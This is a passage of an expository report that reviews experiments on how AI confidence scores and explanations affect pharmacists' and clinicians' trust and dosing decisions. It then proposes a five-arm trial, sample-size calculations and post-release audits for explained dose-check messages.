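The histogram group was also faster on all four kinds of check, by between 0.26 and 1.92 seconds, even though its display had more to read. When the system rightly rejected a drug, the group took 5.41 seconds on average, compared with 6.33 for the group shown only the boxes. However, the histogram group was about seven years younger on average, and only one of its members had worked for more than 20 years, compared with five in the other group. Age and experience may therefore explain some of the difference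 in speed. The checks without AI also used a different set of pictures, which weakens every comparison with them.

Both groups in the trial saw the same four boxes, and only the histogram differed. The boxes are a rough kind of reason, since a red box for "imprint" shows the pharmacist where to look. The trial therefore tested the effect of putting a number beside a reason, but not the effect of the reason itself, and it did not test doses. The result suggests that adding a number makes pharmacists more cautious in general. More caution is of little use for the amoxicillin order, which is already on hold.

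### What the histogram did to trust

*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) analyses another part of the same experiment. After each check with AI advice, the pharmacists learned whether they had been right, then rated their trust in the system.

By the end, the histogram group trusted the system more (P = 0.04), but Kim and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, above the usual limit of 0.05. Average trust over the whole block was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

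The changes in trust from one check to the next are more informative. When the system correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists who saw only the boxes and fell among those who also saw the histogram. In 16 of those 22 checks, the histogram had a wide spread and mixed colours. The pharmacists seem to have trusted the system less because the histogram showed uncertainty, even though the advice was right. Pharmacists could lose trust in a dose checker for the same reason if it showed 62% on an order it correctly flagged.

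When the system approved a wrong drug, trust fell more in the histogram group. Kim and colleagues suggest this happened because the histogram had made the system look certain. If so, the histogram gave no warning on the checks where it is thought to have protected the pharmacists, and the two extra correct decisions would then have come from general caution or chance.

One pharmacist described slowing down whenever the plot turned red and yellow. This is a sensible response to a score, but the pharmacist still has to decide what to look at. In that task, the answer was in two pictures on the screen, but the pharmacist with the amoxicillin order could slow down and still not find out what the child has.

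### Doses with and without an explanation

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) studied doses in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asking 86 intensive-care doctors to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor set hourly rates for fluid through a drip and for a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

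Each doctor worked through 16 cases on a computer, the first four for practice. Some cases contained only the patient's data. Others also included the range of doses that doctors had given to similar patients, a dose from an AI system, or the same AI dose with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different versions, so the researchers could measure how much each addition changed the doses doctors chose.

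| Added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid (mL per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose with an explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI dose clearly influenced the doctors, and the explanation had no measurable further effect. The shifts after seeing other doctors' doses were not statistically significant. The doctors' prescriptions also varied more when a suggested dose was higher than their usual one, and less when it was lower.

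The explanation was weak. The AI system sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends a dose for each. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average, so a doctor could learn why the patient belonged to the group but not why the group should receive that dose. Several doctors commented that the listed measurements made little physiological sense. The result is therefore a reason for caution about lists of influential inputs. It is weaker evidence about a sentence such as "the order gives no indication", which a clinician can confirm by looking at the form.

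Nagendran and colleagues list other possible reasons. The dose alone may already have persuaded everyone open to persuasion, or the doctors may have settled early on a habit of using or ignoring the explanations. The study also couldn't establish whether the AI system improved anyone's prescribing, because nobody knows the best dose for these patients. The screen never showed how certain the system was, so the study can't compare explanations with a certainty score.

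Doctors in training later rated the usefulness of the explanations at 2.22 out of 5, and senior doctors rated it at 1.97. These ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor had followed the explained doses. This is a problem for anyone who bases the design of messages on interviews. Most of the Australian intensive-care staff in the study of deterioration alerts asked for explanations they could act on, but their request doesn't establish that they would act on them.

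### Pharmacists who wanted a rationale

*Discrepancy between perceptions and acceptance of clinical decision support Systems* (Liu, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap between opinion and behaviour. The researchers interviewed 13 critical-care and overnight pharmacists at the Mayo Clinic about an AI system for dosing vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if the dose is too high and fail to cure the infection if it is too low.

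Nine of the 13 pharmacists agreed that such a system could improve their dosing decisions. All 13 then proposed doses for eight patients each before seeing the system's recommendations. The pharmacist's dose differed from the system's in 88 of the 104 cases. Pharmacists kept their original dose in 69 of these. In the other 19, they were willing to change it, mainly because the system's dose was already close to theirs.

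Some pharmacists refused the system's doses because it gave no reasons. One didn't know "what factors AI is based on". Others asked for a risk index, a number showing how likely their own dose was to be too high or too low. One pharmacist might have changed a dose if the system had put the chance of overdosing at 70%. Another wanted 95%, along with the basis for the figure.

A rationale might not have changed their minds, because some refused for reasons that no explanation of the model would have removed. One pharmacist wanted to wait for the laboratory to identify the bacteria, and another wanted a high dose because the infection was in a knee joint, which the drug doesn't easily reach. Liu and colleagues didn't determine which doses were better, so some of the 69 refusals may have been right.

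The pharmacists had committed to a dose before the system contradicted them. A question about someone else's order is less likely to hurt a pharmacist's pride, and a missing indication is easier to accept than a different dose. Pharmacists may therefore receive the amoxicillin message better, but this is a guess.

### Five experts and an uncertain model

Wang and colleagues tested something closer to a reason for uncertainty. Their method, egRUE, divides a model's uncertainty among its inputs, and for images it highlights the regions that contribute most. Five medical experts answered nine questions about a model that classifies blood cells, three for each of these situations:

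| The model's prediction | The model's uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Correct | Low |
| Wrong | High |
| Wrong | Low |

For each question, the expert first saw the cell, the prediction and an uncertainty score, and said how much they agreed with the prediction. The researchers then added the highlighted image and asked whether it raised, lowered or did not change the expert's confidence in the prediction.

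When shown only the score, the experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Half of those 30 responses were to questions where the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, so the score was misleading. The explanation helped when the model was right, where the experts' confidence tended to rise, and when it was wrong and uncertain, where their confidence tended to fall.

When the model was wrong but certain, the explanation made the expert more confident in the wrong prediction in four of the 15 responses. In all four, the expert said that the highlighted regions matched what they themselves were unsure about. Wang and colleagues find this partly reassuring, since the experts had compared the explanation with their own judgement. But a true reason can also do harm this way, because an expert who recognises her own doubt in the display may conclude that the model understands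 the case and trust its answer more.

The same could happen with the amoxicillin order. A pharmacist notices the empty indication field, reads a message that names it, and decides that the system has checked the order properly. She obtains the indication and releases the drug without looking at the allergy list, which the message didn't mention.

According to the paper's abstract, the explanations increased confidence in correct predictions and reduced it in incorrect ones, which leaves out the third situation. The study also had only five participants, too few for firm conclusions. Everyone saw the explanation second, so part of the change in confidence may have come from looking at the cell again. The experts reported changes in confidence but didn't classify the cell again, so the study can't show whether they made fewer mistakes.

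### Cheaper checks or more persuasive advice

One account of how reasons affect readers is that they help by making advice easier to check. A rival account is that reasons persuade people whether or not the advice is right, because people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of quality.

A small calculation shows how one message could have both effects. Suppose a pharmacist checks an order further only if

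p × V > K,

where *p* is the chance, in her view, that the order is wrong, *V* is the time she would willingly spend to catch one wrong order, and *K* is the time the check takes. The values here are invented. If *p* is 10% and *V* is 40 minutes, a check is worth 4 minutes to her. After a generic warning, she would have to repeat the whole check, which takes 5 minutes, so she skips it. If the message names the missing indication, the check is a 2-minute phone call, and she makes it. But suppose the tidy message also convinces her that the order is in good hands, and *p* falls to 4%. The check is then worth only 1.6 minutes to her, and she doesn't call.

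The accounts predict different results when the advice is wrong. If a reason makes advice easier to check, readers should go back to the evidence and be better able to reject bad advice. If it works by persuasion, they should agree more often with good and bad advice alike, and a vague reason should work about as well as a precise one.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of checking. In the study, 56 medical students and doctors each judged whether 24 chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. They received AI advice on every X-ray, and the advice was wrong on six. Half of the participants could open a card that named a region to inspect and a sign to look for there, such as a blunted angle at the base of the lung. The card had no confidence score, heat map or second opinion.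 The table gives the results for the wrong advice.

| When the advice was wrong | No card | Card available |
|---|---|---|
| Glances between the advice and the X-ray, per case | 6.04 | 8.52 |
| Time looking at the X-ray, per case | 4.26 seconds | 5.12 seconds |
| Accepted the advice with no recorded check | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Rejected the advice | 51.2% | 56.5% |

The first two rows support the checking explanation, because the card led people to look at the X-ray again and this effect was larger when the advice was wrong. The third row is less reliable because opening the card counted as a check and only one group had a card.

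Better checking barely improved the decisions. The difference in the last row is about nine decisions, with 168 in each group, and Han and colleagues do not treat it as an improvement in diagnosis. Participants with the card still accepted wrong advice 43.5% of the time. A student who looks again at a faint shadow may still not know what it is. The pharmacist's check gives a clearer result, since "strep throat" is hard to misread, but it requires a phone call rather than a second look.

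The best evidence for persuasion comes from a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin conditions from images. According to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, one version of the AI system gave a prediction and a confidence level with no explanation. Other versions offered similar images, a heat map, or plain-language reasoning written by a language model.

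Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that written explanations raised lay people's accuracy by 13.4% when the AI system was right. When it was wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy by 21.1%, while the prediction alone lowered it by 14.6%. People also became more confident in wrong answers. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* adds that participants often found vague or generic rationales more convincing. These findings match what the persuasion account predicts.

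The physicians were harder to persuade. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the written explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the explanations, though, their confidence better matched whether they were right. The physicians' results are the better guide for a pharmacist, because she too can compare a reason with what she knows. They give no reason to expect that explanations make trained people more accurate than the prediction alone does.

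In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial using radiology cases, Spitzer (2026) found that physicians did 7.2% better when the language model explained its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer (P = 0.040), and 9.7% better than when it gave a list of possible diagnoses (P = 0.004). These figures imply that the list was slightly worse than no explanation. Spitzer attributes the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to physicians finding and correcting the model's errors, which fits the idea that explanations help when people can use them to check the answer. A physician can check each step against the image, but a list gives her more possibilities to consider and no way to choose between them. The message listing eight possible causes for the unverified dose has the same problem.

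Explanations have a poor record of protecting clinicians from deliberately bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study in which explanations failed to do this for clinicians using a tool for choosing psychiatric medication. They also cite a non-clinical experiment in which an explanation increased the influence of AI advice, but a good explanation increased it no more than a poor one.

The advice itself can make clinicians less accurate. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* cites a randomised multicentre study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. The title of an August 2026 study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, reports both a benefit and a harm. Average accuracy can therefore rise even if clinicians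 would have done better alone in some cases.

For untrained readers, this evidence better supports the view that explanations persuade. An explanation seems most likely to help clinicians when it points to something they can inspect. Even then, the evidence that they check more is stronger than the evidence that they make fewer mistakes. But in the experiment with lay people and medical questions, a diagram of the AI system's reasoning made participants check outside sources less.

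In most of these experiments, the explanation supported an answer. The amoxicillin message doesn't offer an answer that could persuade the pharmacist, which may remove much of the danger. Lester and colleagues describe an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which all three versions improved people's decisions, but only an explanation without a recommendation also helped them learn. A message that gives the dose, the range and the missing fact, and leaves the decision to the pharmacist, has the same form.

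Timing may matter as much as content. HospiMedica reports that people in the skin study relied more on the AI system when they saw explanations before forming their own view, and it suggests having users commit to a first opinion. However, Lester and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who saw the advice after deciding agreed less often with both correct and incorrect advice. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues), published by the Michigan group in September 2026, reports a further experiment on timing, with 50 pharmacists and the same kind of pill check.

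### Doses far outside the usual range

The experiment with the most dangerous doses took place in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 doctors examined a mannequin, read its chart and prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for six patients with sepsis. After each prescription, the doctors saw a dose supposedly suggested by an AI system, with four kinds of explanation on the screen. For two of the six patients, the researchers had made the suggested dose dangerously high or low.

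Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses if the system were about to give them automatically. The figure rises to 92% if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. They also said they would stop 29% of the safe doses.

Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 of the doctors, recorded 37% more glances at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones. But the doctors looked no more often at the explanations, the patient's chart or the monitor when a recommendation was unsafe. They had already assessed the patient and chosen their own dose, so an extreme recommendation probably looked wrong at once. Every doctor had the explanations on screen, so the study can't show how they would have done without them.

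The amoxicillin order is harder in one respect, because even a pharmacist with enough experience to recognise a wildly wrong dose can't judge whether 88.9 mg/kg/day is wrong without knowing the child's condition. The doctors in the simulation were also under no time pressure, unlike the doctor and pharmacist in San Francisco who closed alerts about a dose of 38½ tablets.

None of these studies compares a specific reason for doubt with a score alone for a dose outside the usual range. The table shows which parts of that comparison each study included.

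| Study | Concerned a dose | Gave a reason for doubt | Compared it with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lester and colleagues | No | Only rough, and the same for both groups | No, the histogram was an addition |
| Nagendran and colleagues | Yes | No, it explained the recommendation | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes, as highlighted regions | Partly, by adding it after the score |
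| Han and colleagues | No | No, it named what to inspect | No |
| The *Nature Medicine* skin study | No | No, it explained the diagnosis | No, though one version showed a confidence level without an explanation |
| Festor and colleagues | Yes, including extreme ones | No, it explained the recommendation | No |

The only study that included both a reason for doubt and a score had five participants and did not involve doses. Still, a designer who has to choose now can reasonably expect the specific message to prompt more phone calls about the indication than "62% confidence" would, because it makes calling the obvious next step. Some of those calls will be about correct doses, just as the pharmacists who saw the histogram sent back more bottles that were correctly filled.

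## Testing the explanations before and after release

A hospital that adopts the amoxicillin message relies on a prediction about how pharmacists will respond. The hospital can test, in order, whether the stated reason is true, whether readers understand it, and whether the message improves their decisions. The first two tests require few resources, and a message that fails either isn't ready for a trial.

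### Truth and understanding

To test whether the reasons are true, the hospital takes orders that pharmacists have verified, deletes one fact from each, and checks whether the message names that fact. If a language model supplies the reason, the hospital also restores the fact and checks whether the uncertainty falls. The missing fact should vary, and some orders should have two missing facts or none, so that a system can't pass by always naming the indication.

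If a system makes no mistakes on *n* orders, the upper 95% confidence limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. So 60 correct messages about missing indications are still compatible with an error rate of 5%, and it takes about 300 to bring the limit down to 1%.

Expert approval can't replace this test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team developed explanations for a model that recommends insulin doses. Three experts reviewed the explanations, and the team added medical constraints until the experts agreed that the explanations made sense. The constraints changed the explanations, but the model calculated doses exactly as before. Greengrass notes that an explanation is itself an output that people must evaluate.

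Researchers rarely test whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, examined 82 studies with users and list only one that measured this.

The second stage should test readers' understanding rather than ask them whether they understood. After a pharmacist reads the amoxicillin message, the tester closes it and asks her whether the order is on hold, what is missing and who can supply it. The tester then asks what she would do if the prescriber answered "strep throat", a question she can't answer by copying the message. Of the 33 studies in the review that measured understanding, 17 relied only on users' own reports, and two tested it with a questionnaire.

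### A trial with five arms

In the third stage, pharmacists review simulated orders with doses outside the usual range. A panel of specialists decides beforehand which doses are right. For example, 800 mg of amoxicillin twice daily is right for a child with an ear infection and wrong for one with strep throat. The indication field is empty on both orders, but the pharmacist can press a button to ask the prescriber for the indication, and the answer arrives two minutes later. Other buttons request a new weight or open a reference.

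The researchers randomly assign each pharmacist to one of five arms. All five use the same orders.

| Arm | Message on the amoxicillin order |
|---|---|
| No message | None |
| Score | 62% confidence |
| Generic warning | This dose may be inappropriate. Please review before dispensing. |
| Specific true reason | I have not verified this dose because the order gives no indication. |
| Specific false reason | I have not verified this dose because the recorded weight is 14 months old. |

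The order screen shows the daily dose and the label's range in every arm. Otherwise, the specific messages would also save the pharmacist a calculation, and the researchers couldn't separate that benefit from the benefit of the reason. The scores should come from a calibrated system, because a made-up 62% on every order would unfairly disadvantage the arm that shows scores.

The false reason refers to information that is actually missing but would not settle the question. If the false reason were that the record lacked the patient's weight when the screen showed it, the trial would only test whether pharmacists notice an obvious mistake.

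| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Score and no message | The effect of seeing a number |
| Generic warning and no message | The effect of any warning |
| True reason and generic warning | The effect of adding a specific reason |
| True reason and score | The designer's practical choice |
| True reason and false reason | Whether the reason has to be right |

The last comparison tests whether an explanation helps pharmacists check an order or just persuades them that it is wrong. Suppose each pharmacist reviews 20 wrong orders and 20 right ones. The next table gives invented results for two possibilities. In the first, the AI's reason helps pharmacists find the missing fact. In the second, a detailed message convinces them that something is wrong, and they send the order back without looking for that fact.

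| | Errors caught, out of 20 | Correct orders changed, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic warning | 12 | 6 |
| Checking: true reason | 17 | 3 |
| Checking: false reason | 12 | 6 |
| Persuasion: true reason | 16 | 10 |
| Persuasion: false reason | 16 | 10 |

Real results will probably be less clear. If the true reason raised the number of errors caught to 17 and left the number of correct orders changed at 6, it might have directed pharmacists to the indication, or it might have made the warning look serious enough for them to recheck everything. The researchers would need the false-reason arm to tell which, because pharmacists in that arm would catch about 12 errors in the first case and about 17 in the second.

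He and colleagues included a similar condition in their insulin study, shuffling the reasons for ten cases without telling the clinicians. This is acceptable in a simulation if the researchers explain it afterwards, but no hospital should try it on real orders.

Each pharmacist should stay in one arm, because once she has read a message about an empty indication field, she may look at that field on every later order. All five arms should receive the same description of the system, because expectations alone can change performance. *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*, an article from the Finnish research centre FCAI, argues that studies without placebo controls may have favoured AI systems for this reason.

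### Explanations that carry no information

A placebic explanation looks like a reason but conveys no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic experiment, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. For a five-page job, 60% agreed when the researcher gave no reason, 94% when the reason was being in a rush, and 93% when it was the placebic "because I have to make copies".

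Eiband and colleagues tried the same idea with a diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad, and the app recommended a salad for lunch. None of the ten people who saw no explanation chose it, compared with four of the ten who saw placebic explanations and four of the ten who saw real ones. The groups are small, and one of the supposedly empty explanations included a promise of "the best result", which is a substantive claim. But Eiband and colleagues are right to recommend comparing a real explanation with an empty one, because any difference must then come from the content. In the five-arm trial, the generic warning is the empty explanation.

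In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age to claim US Social Security. After each practice question, one group saw a useful explanation, another an empty one, and a third none. All three groups then took a test without help. The useful explanations led to smaller errors than the empty ones (P = 0.0025), but their advantage over no explanation was not statistically significant (P = 0.073). The group that saw useful explanations also earned more bonus pay for accuracy than either of the other groups. People rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

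In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI system more when it explained itself, but much of the increase came from cases where the system was wrong. Their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Other experiments found that explanations can make people trust a system less. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise self-reported trust in any condition and lowered it for the most accurate system. We therefore cannot predict from these studies how a pharmacist would respond to a false reason. She might go to the scales, or she might start ignoring the system's messages.

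### What to record

The trial needs four outcomes:

- the share of wrong orders that the pharmacist catches
- the share of correct orders that she wrongly changes or refuses
- the time she takes, including the wait for the prescriber
- whether she looks up the fact that the message names

The first two results need to be read together, because a pharmacist who refuses every order catches every error. The two-minute wait is needed because a phone call that took no time would make the specific message look better than it is. The look-ups help explain the other results. In the false-reason arm, for example, the log would record whether pharmacists requested a new weight and stopped, or went on to ask for the indication.

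The wrong doses should not all be extreme. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* acknowledges that, because its doses were deliberately extreme, it could show only a lower bound on how likely doctors are to follow dangerous advice. A pharmacist may stop a tenfold overdose whatever the message, so doses at one and a half or two times the limit would make the trial more informative.

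### How many pharmacists

Suppose the researchers want to detect a rise in the share of errors caught from 76.7% to 83.3%, the same difference as in the pill-checking trial. That would mean one more error caught for every 15 wrong orders. The number of independent decisions needed in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 sets the significance level. If the two messages had the same effect, the trial would show a difference only 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, which gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

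The expression in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance. For these two rates, its terms are 0.139 and 0.179, which add up to 0.318. The difference between the rates is 0.0667, and its square is 0.00444. So *n* is 7.85 × 0.318 / 0.00444, or about 560 decisions per arm.

That figure assumes that every decision is independent, as if each came from a different pharmacist. But a careful pharmacist tends to be careful on every order, so her 20 decisions contain less information than 20 decisions by 20 people. The usual correction multiplies *n* by the design effect:

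1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of decisions per pharmacist and ρ is the correlation between decisions by the same pharmacist. With 20 decisions and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. The trial then needs about 1,090 decisions per arm, or 55 pharmacists.

These decisions are about wrong orders, so each pharmacist also reviews 20 correct orders. The researchers need 275 pharmacists for the five arms. Testing all five comparisons creates five chances of a false positive. If the researchers compensate by using a 1% significance level for each comparison, they need 82 pharmacists per arm, or 410 in total.

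The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and a pilot study should test it. At 0.10, the trial would need 82 pharmacists per arm even at the 5% level. Giving each pharmacist more orders helps only a little, because at a correlation of 0.05 even an unlimited number of decisions by one pharmacist gives no more information than 20 independent decisions. The formula also does not account for differences between orders. If all the wrong orders were for amoxicillin, the result might not apply to insulin.

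Few research groups could recruit this many people. The studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed had 34.5 participants on average, and 21 of the 41 purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer. Several hospitals could run the trial together, or the trial could start with only the generic, true and false messages, which would take 165 pharmacists. A larger effect would take far fewer pharmacists to detect. If the true reason raised the share of errors caught from 76.7% to 90%, 12 pharmacists per arm would be enough by the same formula.

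Explanations can be tested on language models instead of people. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two models as judges, which were right 45.0% of the time with no explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo. The differences were not significant, and even larger ones would be weak evidence of how an explanation would affect a pharmacist with a queue of families waiting.

### Ratings and override rates

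Surveys are much cheaper than such a trial, but they measure reported trust and confidence rather than behaviour. In He and colleagues' study, junior clinicians chose insulin doses more accurately with the explained system, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups reported more confidence. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) gave people baseless explanations for predictions about Eurovision songs. Fewer of them followed the AI system than in a group without explanations, yet they reported trusting it more. Only 31 of the 80 participants completed the trust questionnaire, so the finding on trust is weak, but a hospital that relied on the survey alone would have wrongly concluded that the explanations made people more likely to follow the system.

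*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* distinguishes three concepts that surveys often conflate. Trust is a belief that the system is reliable, reliance is the use of its advice, and appropriate reliance is use that matches the advice's accuracy. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found that about 30 of the 82 studies they reviewed measured trust and two measured reliance. They define reliance as willingness to hand control to the system.

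*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 larger studies of clinicians. Only five measured attitudes, actions and performance together. Of the 13 that tested whether explanations changed performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. Explanations could also raise trust in wrong advice, so a hospital can't tell from a rise in trust whether performance has improved, stayed the same or declined.

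Override rates come from real behaviour, but they are no easier to interpret. Suppose the system holds 100 orders, 20 of which have the wrong dose. Perfect reviewers change those 20 and override the message to release the other 80, so their override rate is 80%. Reviewers who release 80 orders at random have the same override rate, but on average they catch only four errors and change 16 correct doses. Reviewers who obey every message have an override rate of zero and change all 80 correct doses.

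*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, groups lower override rates and fewer second opinions with positive changes in clinicians' behaviour, but the message about the amoxicillin order should prompt a second opinion. The hospital should also separately count orders that a prescriber releases after supplying the indication, because she has answered the message rather than dismissed it.

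### Monitoring after release

Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed took place in real clinical settings. A hospital therefore has to keep testing the explanations after release, and a regular audit of overrides is the most useful place to start. Two pharmacists judge a random sample without seeing what the prescriber decided. They record whether the dose was right and whether the reason the system gave was what actually prevented it from verifying the dose.

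The hospital should also track how often each reason is correct. In this invented month, a reason counts as correct if the named fact was enough to complete the check.

| Stated reason | Messages | Named fact completed the check |
|---|---|---|
| No indication | 300 | 276 (92%) |
| Old weight | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Sources disagree | 20 | 15 (75%) |

The overall rate of 78% hides the problem with old weights. The system is probably naming the weight when something else is missing, and developers should fix or withdraw that message. When nobody looked up the named fact, the auditors have to look it up themselves, or the table will cover only the messages that people took seriously.

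Errors that trigger no message are harder to find, and the hospital can't rely on clinicians to spot them. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants missed prescribing errors when the software raised no alert, and made far fewer errors when it correctly raised one.

A small sample of silent orders can be falsely reassuring. Suppose the hospital checks 10,000 orders in a month, sends messages about 400, and finds 40 wrong doses among them. Auditors then review 300 of the 9,600 silent orders and find no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 1% of the silent orders, or 96, could still be wrong, which is more than twice the number of errors the system caught. The auditors can narrow this range by reviewing more orders, and they should also look separately at high-risk drugs and at doses just inside the limits.

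Pharmacists' skills may also change. Greengrass proposes periodically testing clinicians without AI support. For dose checks, the hospital could give pharmacists a few practice orders with no messages and see whether they still notice an empty indication field.

The system can become wrong even if its software stays the same. A manufacturer may introduce a new strength of liquid amoxicillin, a journal may correct a guideline, or a new order form may move the indication to another field. The hospital should keep the test orders from the first stage and rerun them after every change to a drug, reference, form, model or message template. *When Silence Signals Safety*, an editorial on AI prescription checks (Zavaleta-Monestel, Mora-Jiménez and Arguedas-Chacón, 2026), recommends naming an accountable owner and setting the thresholds for intervention in advance. For example, the owner could withdraw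 any reason that is correct less than 80% of the time. In the invented month, that rule would withdraw the messages about old weights and conflicting sources. The message about conflicting sources had only 20 cases, so the rule also needs a minimum number of cases.
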